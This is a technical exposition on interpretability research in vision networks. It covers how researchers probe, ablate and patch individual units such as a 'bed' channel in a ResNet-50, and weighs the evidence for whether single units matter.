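Identity, gender and viewpoint were easier to tell apart along the layer's principal components than in individual units. These components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Identity was mainly in the first 150 or so, gender mainly between the 150th and the 200th, and viewpoint mainly beyond that. Each of the 512 units mixed components from all three ranges.

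### Telling these codes apart

One way to distinguish the codes is to limit how many units a probe may read. The researcher finds the best probe with one unit, then two, four and so on, and plots its accuracy on held-out data. Gurnee and colleagues used this method, called sparse probing, on language models in 2023. If one unit does as well as the whole layer, that unit is enough to read the concept, but copies or a strong leak could produce the same result. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe gains units, no single unit has all the information.

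Testing random groups of units can help to show whether a concept is spread over many units or carried by one. If a signal with a D/s of 20 is spread over 512 units, one random unit typically has an AUC of 0.73, four have 0.89 and sixteen have 0.99. If a single dedicated unit carries the concept, a random group of sixteen includes that unit only 3% of the time and otherwise performs at chance. The consistent results that Nanda, Parde and their colleagues got from random groups therefore count against single dedicated units for the distinctions they tested.

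Another test removes the best unit from the data and retrains the probe on the rest. If accuracy falls to chance, the other units in that layer contain no information that this kind of probe can use. If accuracy barely changes, the information is also elsewhere in the layer. For a whole layer with a D/s of 20, removing the best of 512 units would reduce the separation only to 19.8. The test doesn't change the network itself, so it shows what an observer could read from the layer but not which units the network uses.

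Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) carried out a more thorough version of this test in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which responded to mixtures of several aspects of a task. The researchers eliminated every cell's individual selectivity to one aspect, rather than leaving out one neuron, and could still decode that aspect from the population. This is possible because a cell can have the same average response to two objects and still respond differently to them in a particular context. A decoder that reads many such cells can use those differences, but a search that scores units one at a time by their average response would find nothing.

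A third comparison is with random directions. If a unit with a separation of 4 is the only one that carries a concept, a typical random mixture of 512 units has a separation of only 0.18 and an AUC of 0.55, and the best of 512 random mixtures reaches about 0.66. If the unit's score comes from leakage, random mixtures will score as well as units. The comparison should include all the scores, not just the highest, because in the layer with 50 copies, every copy has an AUC of 0.92, but only one or two of 512 random mixtures reach that score.

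| How the layer carries beds | Sixteen random units | Probe without the best unit | Typical random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dedicated unit | usually at chance | at chance | far worse than the bed unit |
| 50 noisy copies | usually well above chance | almost unchanged | worse than the copies |
| Leak into all 512 units | near-perfect | almost unchanged | as good as a typical unit |

Superposition is missing from the table because its results depend on how features are arranged across units. In the two-unit example, removing unit 1 leaves only unit 2, which gives zero for both a bed and an empty picture. The probe can no longer tell them apart, even though unit 1 was never dedicated to beds. In a large layer where each feature is spread over many units, removing one unit would hardly matter. Looking at what else activates the unit is a better test for superposition. False alarms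 that fall into clear groups, such as tandem bicycles, suggest other features, while a random assortment looks more like noise.

### The case for special units

Parde and colleagues conclude that we should not expect single units to be tuned to meaningful features. They argue that any set of perpendicular axes would serve the network equally well, so training is very unlikely to settle on one that people can interpret. This is plausible for the layer they studied. A ResNet-101 normally ends in 2,048 channels, so the 512 units in their study probably come from an added layer. The training method rescales the units' values to a fixed overall length before passing them to a linear classifier, and neither the rescaling nor the classifier favours particular axes. If no ReLU acts on those units, the result is close to what we would expect from the architecture.

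In most layers of a convolutional residual network, however, ReLU gives the units' axes a special role. Leakage alone also cannot explain the result of the rotation test on AlexNet, but a ResNet-50 gave the opposite result, so it is unclear how far that argument extends to residual networks.

People who think some units are special also point out that specialised units can exist alongside mixed ones. In Wang and colleagues' face network, the identity-selective units could also distinguish people who had not been used to select those units. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex responded only to a number, only to its place in the order, or only to the decision, while others responded to combinations of these. It suggests that the strongly selective neurons may be important nodes in the network,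 and that the mixed ones widen the range of possible computations.

However, a highly selective neuron need not be a separate kind of cell. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, mixed selectivity implies a continuous spectrum, in which the weight of each feature varies from cell to cell. Some cells will then be highly selective because they are at one end of the spectrum. Whether a unit is special therefore depends on how far it stands out from the others. In the random layer of 512 units, the best separation was about 3.2 times the typical one, so a unit with ten times the typical separation would need another explanation. The JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B may be such a unit. Its F1 score is well separated from that of the second neuron that responded to JavaScript, and an evenly spread signal would be unlikely to leave so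 wide a gap.

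## What happens when a selective unit is removed

The JavaScript neuron in Pythia-6.9B clearly stands out from its neighbours, but a unit can stand out without contributing to the network's output. The most direct way to test whether it contributes is ablation, which means disabling the unit and seeing what the network can no longer do. Removing a highly selective unit usually leaves a network's overall accuracy almost unchanged, but it can badly damage recognition of a few kinds of picture.

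### How an ablation works

A researcher first records how well a trained network performs on held-out images. She then fixes one unit's activation at a value that does not depend on the image, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and runs the same images again. In a convolutional network, she fixes the whole channel at every image position. She does not retrain the network before the second run, because the remaining units could adapt to the unit's removal. The drop in performance measures how much the network relied on the unit.

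The experimenter also has to choose what value replaces the unit's output. Suppose 5% of pictures show a bed, and a unit outputs 10 for each of those and 0 for every other picture.

| Ablation | Value when there is a bed | Value when there is no bed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampled | 10 in 5% of cases, otherwise 0 | 10 in 5% of cases, otherwise 0 |

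All three ablations remove the unit's information about beds, but they affect later layers differently. Zero is a natural choice for this unit because its value is usually zero. But if a unit always varies between 4 and 6, later layers never normally receive a zero from it. Suppose one of those layers computes max(0, 3 − a), where a is the unit's activation. It normally outputs 0, but it outputs 3 for every picture once a is set to zero. Some of the damage would then come from the unusual value rather than the lost information.

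Mean ablation avoids that problem, but it sets the bed unit to 0.5 on every picture, a faint bed signal even where there is no bed. Resampling replaces the unit's value with its value on another picture chosen at random. Later layers then receive only values that the unit produces, but some of them signal a bed in a picture of a street. Morcos and colleagues compared setting units to zero with setting them to their mean in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that using the mean did significantly more damage, probably because many ReLU units, like the bed unit, output zero for most pictures. Most of the experiments below set units to zero.

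Where the researcher intervenes also matters in a residual network. In the earlier example with four blocks, setting the channel to zero after block 3 would remove the bed signal, even though block 2 computed it. An ablation on the residual stream can therefore show that later layers depend on a value without showing where the network computed it.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They scored each unit with the class selectivity index, which compares its average activation for its preferred class with its average for the other classes. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how the network's loss on test images changed. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if more selective units always do more damage when removed, −1 if they always do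 less, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

In a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing other units. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Combining the layers probably also made the correlation more negative, because selectivity rose with depth while removing a unit did more damage in early layers.

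The third network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, is the closest to the main case here. Removing its highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the tests with mutual information instead of the selectivity index, so the index's weaknesses cannot fully explain the result.

Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new pictures also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any single unit. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead people about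 how networks work. But they tested selectivity for the labelled classes, and left open whether the result extends to other features, such as beds in a network that classifies scenes.

### The damage falls on particular classes

An average over hundreds of classes can hide a large loss in a few of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* therefore measured the accuracy of each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, the team removed one unit from the last convolutional layer. The pictures that activated this unit most strongly showed beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Each class counts for 1/365 of the overall figure, so these two losses together lower it by about 0.1 points.

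Many other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, even though no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Chance explains some of these drops, since the worst-hit class is the most extreme of 365 results. But each class had 200 test pictures, so removing the bed unit meant about 46 fewer correct answers for "youth hostel", which is hard to attribute to chance.

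The team confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. Morcos and colleagues had averaged over classes, so the two sets of results are compatible. The team also trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 classes a unit's removal would damage most. Using the unit's selectivity for each class, it was right 38% of the time, and using the unit's match with labelled concepts gave almost the same accuracy. This is far better than guessing, but the predictions were still wrong for most units.

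For a stricter comparison, the team removed a random mixture of units instead of a single unit, by rotating the layer's axes at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back. Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage by chance, but it does so equally in both tests. Removing single units damaged particular classes more than removing random mixtures did, both in AlexNet and in the last stage of a ResNet-18, though the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The ResNet-18 result appears only as a graph, but it is some of the best evidence that single units in a deep residual layer have a special role. The earlier rotation test on a ResNet-50 suggested the opposite, but it measured what units respond to, while this one measures what the network loses without them.

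The bed unit's effect is probably larger than we should expect from a residual network. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the damage that single ablations did to particular classes, and residual networks use batch normalisation throughout. Dropout had an even stronger effect. It switches off a random half of a layer's channels in each batch during training, which makes the network less likely to rely on any one of them. With dropout on the last convolutional layer, fewer of that layer's units were interpretable and removing one did much less damage, but removing a unit from the layer before did more damage.

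### Twenty units for a ski resort

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* extended the argument from single units to small groups. It used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer and no skip connections. For each class, the researchers set every unit to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell. They measured accuracy on a balanced test of distinguishing that class from all the others, where chance is 50%. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing only those four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

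They then removed the 20 most important units, and in a separate test kept those 20 and removed the other 492.

| Units in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to chance, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training pictures and measured accuracy on held-out ones, so the choice of units did not inflate the results.

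The two tests locate features better together than either does alone. Removing the group shows that the network needs something in it, and keeping only the group shows that the other 492 units add little for that class. A class therefore depends on about 4% of the layer, which is far more than one unit but far from an even spread. The study also found that the most interpretable units were important to many classes, and that units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. This pattern makes sense if the units detect objects such as snow and trees, which appear in many kinds of scene. It also explains why a unit's selectivity for a single class can be a poor guide to what the unit contributes.

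The same study removed units from a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the area covered by trees by 53.3%. The buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. Nearly half the tree area remained, so those 20 units were not the network's only source of trees. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Setting 23 "Van Gogh" neurons to zero removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts. The generator still produced dogs after the researchers set all 14 "dog" neurons to zero.

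### Training a network without selective units

Ablation can only test a network that training has already produced with its selective units in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to develop such units at all. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

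They averaged the class selectivity index over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer because its units have to be selective for classes. If α is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect.

A ResNet-18 given ordinary training on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. At the highest setting,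 the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalty might only have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, a low-selectivity network should have resembled an ordinary one as closely as it resembled another low-selectivity network. It resembled the ordinary one less at every penalty strength except the weakest. Second, they searched for the mixtures of units with the highest possible selectivity, and found that this maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger.

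The exception to the second check is in the last two convolutional layers of both networks, where the maximum hardly changed, whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that closeness to the output may weaken the penalty's effect. The exception matters because most concept units appear in deep layers, and the results don't rule out that some selectivity there moved from single units to mixtures.

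The experiment shows that a residual network can classify pictures well even when its units are much less selective than usual, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. A network trained with the penalty has different weights throughout, and its later layers developed along with its less selective units. In an ordinary network, the later layers developed along with the bed unit and may depend on it.

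The importance of selective units may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed ResNet-50s as they trained on ImageNet. Class-selective units appeared within the first few passes through the training images, then became much rarer without disappearing. Removing single units showed that the selective ones were important in this early phase. Suppressing selectivity early prevented the network from training successfully, but suppressing it later had little effect on final accuracy. The study suggests that the selective units in a finished network are partly left over from early training. The harm from early suppression is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 that improved when Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity throughout training, though the networks and datasets differed.

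### When two units do the same job

Redundancy is the main reason why an ablation that changes nothing proves little. Suppose two units, a and b, both output 1 when there is a bed, and a later layer computes

output = min(1, a + b)

A layer with a ReLU can compute min(1, a + b), because this equals 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). With both units in place, their sum is 2 and the output is 1.

| Units set to zero | a + b | Output | Damage |
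|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If either of two units is enough to produce an output of 1, removing one does no damage, but removing both reduces the output to 0. The joint damage is 1, while the separate damages add up to 0, so a researcher who removes one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The opposite can also happen. If the later layer computes max(0, a + b − 1), it needs both units, and removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. The separate damages then add up to 2, although the output was only 1. The damage from removing a single unit is therefore not its share of the concept, and we can't add these damages up across units.

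Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such interactions in a small network trained on handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one unit reduced accuracy by 44.5 points, removing another reduced it by only 1.4, and removing a third reduced it by 11.6, mostly by damaging recognition of the digit 1. Removing two units together could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the sixes correctly after losing either unit alone but misclassified those same sixes after losing both.

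Removing units can also improve accuracy on some classes. Removing one pair raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 percentage points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points when each unit was removed alone. Overall accuracy can therefore change little even when accuracy on some classes falls, because gains on other classes offset the losses.

Testing every pair is practical with 20 units, which make 190 pairs. The 2,048 channels in the last stage of a ResNet-50 make about 2.1 million pairs, and far more groups of three or more. As a shortcut, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* removed the unit that did the most damage to each class, then the unit that did the most additional damage, and so on. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing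 random units made almost no difference. This method can still miss redundant pairs. In the example above, removing a or b alone does no damage, so the search can pass over both.

Meyes and colleagues also tested how well a damaged network recovers by removing a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers in a VGG-19 and then retraining the network. After one pass through the training images, its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) was within a percentage point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's filters, retraining brought accuracy back to within four points. The remaining filters could evidently learn to perform most of the layer's function, but we can't infer that they were already performing it before the damage.

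### Removing whole groups of selective units

Removing units in groups avoids some of the trouble with redundancy, as long as the redundant units are in the same group. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups, based on how much more strongly each unit activates for a target class than for other classes and how strongly it activates on average. They then set one group at a time to zero and measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

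The experiments covered AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. In all four, removing the group of units that were both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, it pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. In ResNet-101, which was tested on only eight classes, several other groups mattered too. Selectivity alone was a weaker guide to the damage because it doesn't distinguish very active units from nearly silent ones.

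Hayne and colleagues also trained a probe on each group's activations. Probes worked well both on units that responded strongly to the target class and on units that responded more to everything else. Removing the second kind did not reduce the network's ability to identify the class, so the network apparently doesn't need these units to recognise it, even though they carry information about it. However, zero ablation may exaggerate the contrast. Setting a unit to zero hardly changes it if it is already nearly inactive for a class, so the test can't show whether the network depends on that low activation. Replacing the unit's value with the mean or a resampled value would test that better.

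Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed all the units selective for a category together. Their network was an AlexNet trained without labels to distinguish each picture from every other. They identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, then trained a classifier to predict ImageNet classes from the last layer's output. Setting the face units in all layers to zero reduced top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes with the largest drops. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points.

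Prince and colleagues chose the worst-hit classes using one set of pictures and measured the damage on another, so the way they chose the classes does not explain this contrast. When they removed random groups of the same size, the damage no longer varied meaningfully between classes. When they removed the selective groups, classes that had activated those units more strongly generally lost more accuracy, and the correlation between activation and the change in accuracy averaged −0.57.

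ImageNet has no class for faces. The classes most impaired by removing the face units included several breeds of dog, along with seat belts and cradles, which often appear with people. The network clearly uses these units, but not only for human faces. The groups were also large, with more than a third of the units in one layer selective for one of the four categories. The experiment therefore supports a division of labour between populations of units, but it provides little evidence about whether any single face unit matters.

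Several studies found similar effects in other kinds of network. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) arranged a model's units on a sheet, where face-selective units formed a cluster. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units impaired face recognition, and artificially activating the cluster biased the model towards faces whatever the picture showed. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 26 neurons in an audio model that were specific to classical music and jazz. This affected recognition of those genres more than removing random neurons did, and it improved recognition of country and pop.

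Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, examined 35 networks and found category-selective units in all the trained ones but not in the untrained ones. They then used ablation to test whether these units were needed to predict how category-selective regions of the human brain respond to pictures, and found them neither necessary nor sufficient. This result counts against treating a network's face units as a model of the brain's face regions. It does not conflict with the recognition losses that Prince and colleagues measured, because the study did not test the networks' own recognition performance.

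Researchers can also choose units by their contribution to the output instead of their selectivity. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) grouped channels that jointly contribute to a network's output and found the groups most closely associated with each ImageNet class. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the channels associated with a class produced a network that accurately classified only that class. In a layer of 2,048 channels, 2% would be about 41, so even a method designed to find the channels that matter for one class does not narrow them down to a single unit.

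## How to test whether the network uses the unit

Setting a unit to zero can hurt the network's performance just because later layers don't normally receive a zero from it. An ablation can therefore show that the network depends on a unit without showing that it depends on the unit's information about beds. If a unit outputs 5.0 for every picture without a bed and 5.2 for every picture with one, a researcher testing whether the network uses that information has to change only the 0.2 difference.

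### Present, used, and used for what

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between what an observer could decode from part of a network and what the rest of the network actually decodes from it. They cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much the model's behaviour depended on a property. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. We should expect a residual network to contain plenty of unused information, because the skip path carries a value forward whether or not any later block uses it.

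Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention may show that changing a unit changes the answer, while several accounts of what the unit does predict the same change. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon sing normally again. The sudden silencing evidently disturbs other circuits too, so the loss of song doesn't measure what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

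### Setting up the test

Suppose we want to test channel 900 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. We take its value on the residual stream after the first of the three blocks in the last stage, so two more blocks and the final classifier follow. ImageNet has classes for four-poster beds and wardrobes. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let y be the four-poster logit minus the wardrobe logit. The numbers in this example are invented.

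The researcher should write down the prediction before running the test, because with 1,000 classes some pair of logits will move whatever the researcher does, and it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards. If later layers use channel 900 to recognise beds, then setting the channel to its bed value in a picture without a bed should raise y. It should hardly affect an unrelated comparison, such as canoe against speedboat.

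The test next needs pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, such as a bedroom and the same bedroom with the bed edited out. Editing leaves traces, so some pairs should start from a room without a bed and have one pasted in. A few more pairs, with a different large object removed, show whether the channel responds to the editing itself.

Ablating the channel is a quick first test, preferably done by replacing its values with ones resampled from other pictures. If this hurts the network's performance, later layers depend on something the channel outputs. More tests are needed if performance doesn't drop, because another unit may have the same function.

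The main experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs the network on the picture with the bed and records channel 900 at all 49 positions of its grid. She then runs the picture without the bed, overwrites the channel with the recorded values, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Their input differs from that of the ordinary no-bed run only in this channel. She also does the reverse, putting the no-bed values into the run with the bed.

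### What share of the difference one unit restores

To compare results across units, we divide the effect of patching by the whole difference between the two pictures:

share restored by inserting = (y(no bed, patched) − y(no bed)) / (y(bed) − y(no bed))

share lost by removing = (y(bed) − y(bed, patched)) / (y(bed) − y(no bed))

Suppose y is 6.0 with the bed and 1.0 without it, a difference of 5.0. If inserting the unit's bed value into the no-bed run raises y from 1.0 to 2.5, it restores 1.5/5.0, or 30%, of the difference. If removing the bed value from the bed run lowers y from 6.0 to 5.2, the loss is 0.8/5.0, or 16%.

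The two shares can differ much more than this. Suppose we patch only a, one of the two bed units a and b from the ablation example.

| How the later layer combines the units | Restored by inserting a | Lost by removing a |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | 100% | 0% |
| Both are needed: max(0, a + b − 1) | 0% | 100% |
| They add up: (a + b)/2 | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a unit completely.

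Averaging the shares over pairs can give an absurd result when some pairs have small differences. If one pair has a difference of 5.0 and patching restores 1.0 of it, the share is 20%. If another has a difference of 0.1 and patching moves y by 0.2, the share is 200%. The average share is then 110%. Dividing the total effect by the total difference instead gives 1.2/5.1, or about 24%.

Patching all 2,048 channels at this point must restore exactly 100%, since later layers receive nothing else. If it doesn't, the code has a bug.

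The researcher should also try values in between. At each position she sets the channel to

a(no bed) + t × (a(bed) − a(no bed))

for t = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If y rises steadily, later layers respond to the amount of bed signal. If nothing happens until t reaches 3, the effect occurs only at values that beds do not produce, and it says little about how the network handles beds.

### Following the effect to the output

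Channel 900 can reach the classifier directly, along the skip path, or indirectly, through the convolutions of the two remaining blocks. The direct part is easy to calculate. The classifier averages each channel over the image and multiplies the average by one weight for each class. Suppose the channel's average is 0.5 without the bed and 2.5 with it, and that its weight for "four-poster" exceeds its weight for "wardrobe" by 0.6. As long as no ReLU on the way cuts off a sum, the direct effect on y is

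(2.5 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 1.2

Inserting the bed value raised y by 1.5, of which 1.2 was the direct effect and 0.3 came through the later blocks. We can check this by repeating the patch while holding what those blocks add at its original values, which should raise y by exactly 1.2. Letting what one block adds change at a time then shows which blocks produce the other 0.3.

The weights also help show what role the channel plays. The difference of 0.6 could come from a weight of 0.6 for "four-poster" and 0 for "wardrobe", in which case the channel is direct evidence for beds. It could also come from a weight of 0 for "four-poster" and −0.6 for "wardrobe", in which case the channel is only evidence against wardrobes and has no direct effect on the four-poster logit. The patching test gives the same result in both cases because y is the difference between the two logits, but looking at each logit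 separately distinguishes them.

### What to compare the unit with

Whether 30% is a large effect depends on how much other units affect y. The researcher should repeat the patch with random channels from the same layer whose average and spread resemble those of channel 900. Most of them will barely differ between the two pictures, so she should also shift them by as many standard deviations as a bed shifts channel 900. This shows whether any disturbance of that size would move y. She should also run the same test on the next most informative channels, because channel 900 may be one of many that have a similar effect.

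The last comparison is with the full concept direction, which may mix all the channels. Let x be the list of activations in the picture being patched, s the list from the other picture, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

x′ = x + ((s − x) · v) v

If v lies along one unit's axis, patching along v changes only that unit, so patching a single unit is a special case. A simple choice for v is the difference between the average activations on inputs with and without a bed, scaled to length 1.

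Researchers can also learn the direction. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the layer's axes such that patching a few of the new coordinates changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. In the original method, the researcher has to work out by hand how many coordinates the concept needs, but the paper's extension learns this too. The search maximises interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), this measures how similar the outputs of the network and of a simpler model of it are after matching interventions. For beds, the simpler model might be a single switch for "bed", and the score would be the share of patched pictures where the network answers as the switch implies. The measure assumes that different concepts occupy separate activations, which may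 not hold in practice. For example, a channel that fires for both beds and tandem bicycles would violate this assumption.

The comparisons for channel 900 might come out like this:

| Patched from the bed picture into the no-bed picture | Share restored |
|---|---|
| Channel 900 | 30% |
| Next-best channel | 7% |
| Matched random channels, on average | 0.2% |
| Bed direction across all channels | 85% |
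| All 2,048 channels | 100% |

Channel 900 would then be by far the most important single channel for beds, even though the bed direction restores nearly three times as much. If the next-best channel had restored 28% instead of 7%, at least two channels in the layer would be about equally important for beds, and the search would have picked 900 largely by chance.

Finally, the results should hold on new pairs that weren't used to choose the channel, including bunk beds, hospital beds and beds in odd places. Training a second network would also help. Its channel 900 will have no special relation to the original one, so the test is whether any of its channels has the same role. Hu and colleagues point to language-model studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. A similar result here would support the account of the computation but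 weaken the case that the particular unit is important.

### When later layers make up for the change

Removing the bed value in the example should have cost 1.2 through the direct route alone, yet y fell by only 0.8. The later blocks must have given back 0.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = change in the correct answer's logit − change in the component's direct effect

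which here is −0.8 − (−1.2) = 0.4. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text. In several families of language model, later layers partly made up for the loss of many heads. The amount varied enormously from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without a head that had been helping.

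The causes they found for this repair are less purposeful than a backup system. One is normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. By a rough estimate, this accounts for up to 30% of the repair. A ResNet-50 doesn't have this problem, because its batch normalisation uses fixed constants after training.

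The other cause could easily occur in a ResNet. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other unit has compensated for the removal. The component's net contribution was always 0.3x, less than its direct effect of x. This might be happening in the block where Longon found that the contribution fell as the incoming value rose.

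Neither the direct effect nor the total effect is the unit's true importance, so it makes sense to report both. If other units might act as backups, the researcher can patch all the suspected units at the same time. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice preparing a movement. Activity in the planning area soon recovered when the experimenters silenced it in one half of the brain, but when they silenced it in both halves, it did not recover before the movement was due.

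Rushing and Nanda also see compensation as less of a problem than it might seem, because it is usually incomplete and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when ablation underestimates their importance. Researchers are likely to misjudge only the borderline units.

### Values that no picture would produce

A patch can also have too large an effect, because it puts the network into a state that no input would cause. Rushing and Nanda raise this problem for ablations in general. In a small model, zeroing the output of one head in the last attention layer could raise the logit of the correct answer even though the head was contributing to it, because zeroing changed the normalisation. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation fixed, patching only particular paths, or avoiding zero ablation.

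Taking the values from a real picture helps, but the combination can still be unrealistic. With channel 900 at its bed value and every other channel at its no-bed value, the layer represents a bed without pillows, legs or a headboard. Later blocks may never have received such a combination during training. A result is more convincing if small values of t have a proportionate effect, and if the patched state is no further from the layer's states on real pictures than those states are from one another.

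### A unit that carries something else

Beds usually come with quilts. If channel 900 responds to quilts rather than beds, editing out the bed still changes its response because the quilt goes too, and patching the channel moves the quilt signal. The channel would pass every test in the protocol so far, and we would wrongly conclude that it encodes beds.

Images of bare bed frames and of quilts on sofas can separate beds from quilts. If the channel's value from a quilt on a sofa raises y as much as its value from a bed does, and its value from a bare frame has no effect, the channel encodes quilts rather than beds. The network may well rely on quilts to recognise four-posters, in which case it would still be using the channel.

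### A direction that wakes a silent unit

Patching along a direction can mislead in a way that patching one unit cannot. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) show that such a patch can change the output as if it had changed a feature, when it has instead activated a dormant pathway that the network does not use for that feature.

In a simple example, a network has three units, p, q and r, and its output is q + r. Unit p responds to beds, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing q would change the output, but q is always zero. Unit r both responds to beds and affects the output.

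| | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with a bed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture without a bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bed, patched along an equal mix of p and q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The patch restores half of the difference without changing r. This happens because p differs between the pictures and the direction combines p with q, so moving along it also switches q on. Patching p and q completely, instead of along the mixture, tests for this. It sets q to its value in the bed picture, which is zero, so the output doesn't change.

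In this example, a search that maximised the effect would produce a mixture of all three units in the ratio 1:1:2, which restores 150% of the difference. A share well above 100% is therefore a warning sign. The direction from the difference in averages avoids this problem here because q has the same value in both pictures and so gets no weight.

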